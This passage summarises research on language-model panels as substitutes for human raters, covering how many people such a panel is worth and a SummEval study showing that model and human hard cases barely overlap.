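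The panel of models was worth between 2.3 and 3.8 people, depending on the collection. Even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth no more than about four people, because the models share many of their errors. These figures measure how well the panel reproduces the spread of human opinion. A panel could do better at picking the most popular answer, and a mixed panel of models and people might do better at both tasks.

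Disagreement among model raters may be a poor guide to which items a developer should pay people to rate. Cong and colleagues had 17 small open models score the SummEval summaries and compared the hard cases, where scores strayed furthest from the Rasch model's predictions, for models and for people. The two sets were only weakly correlated (0.15). Hard cases were most common for models when the criterion was consistency with the source, and for people when it was coherence. A developer who sent people only the items on which the models disagreed would have sent many that people found easy and missed many on which people disagreed.
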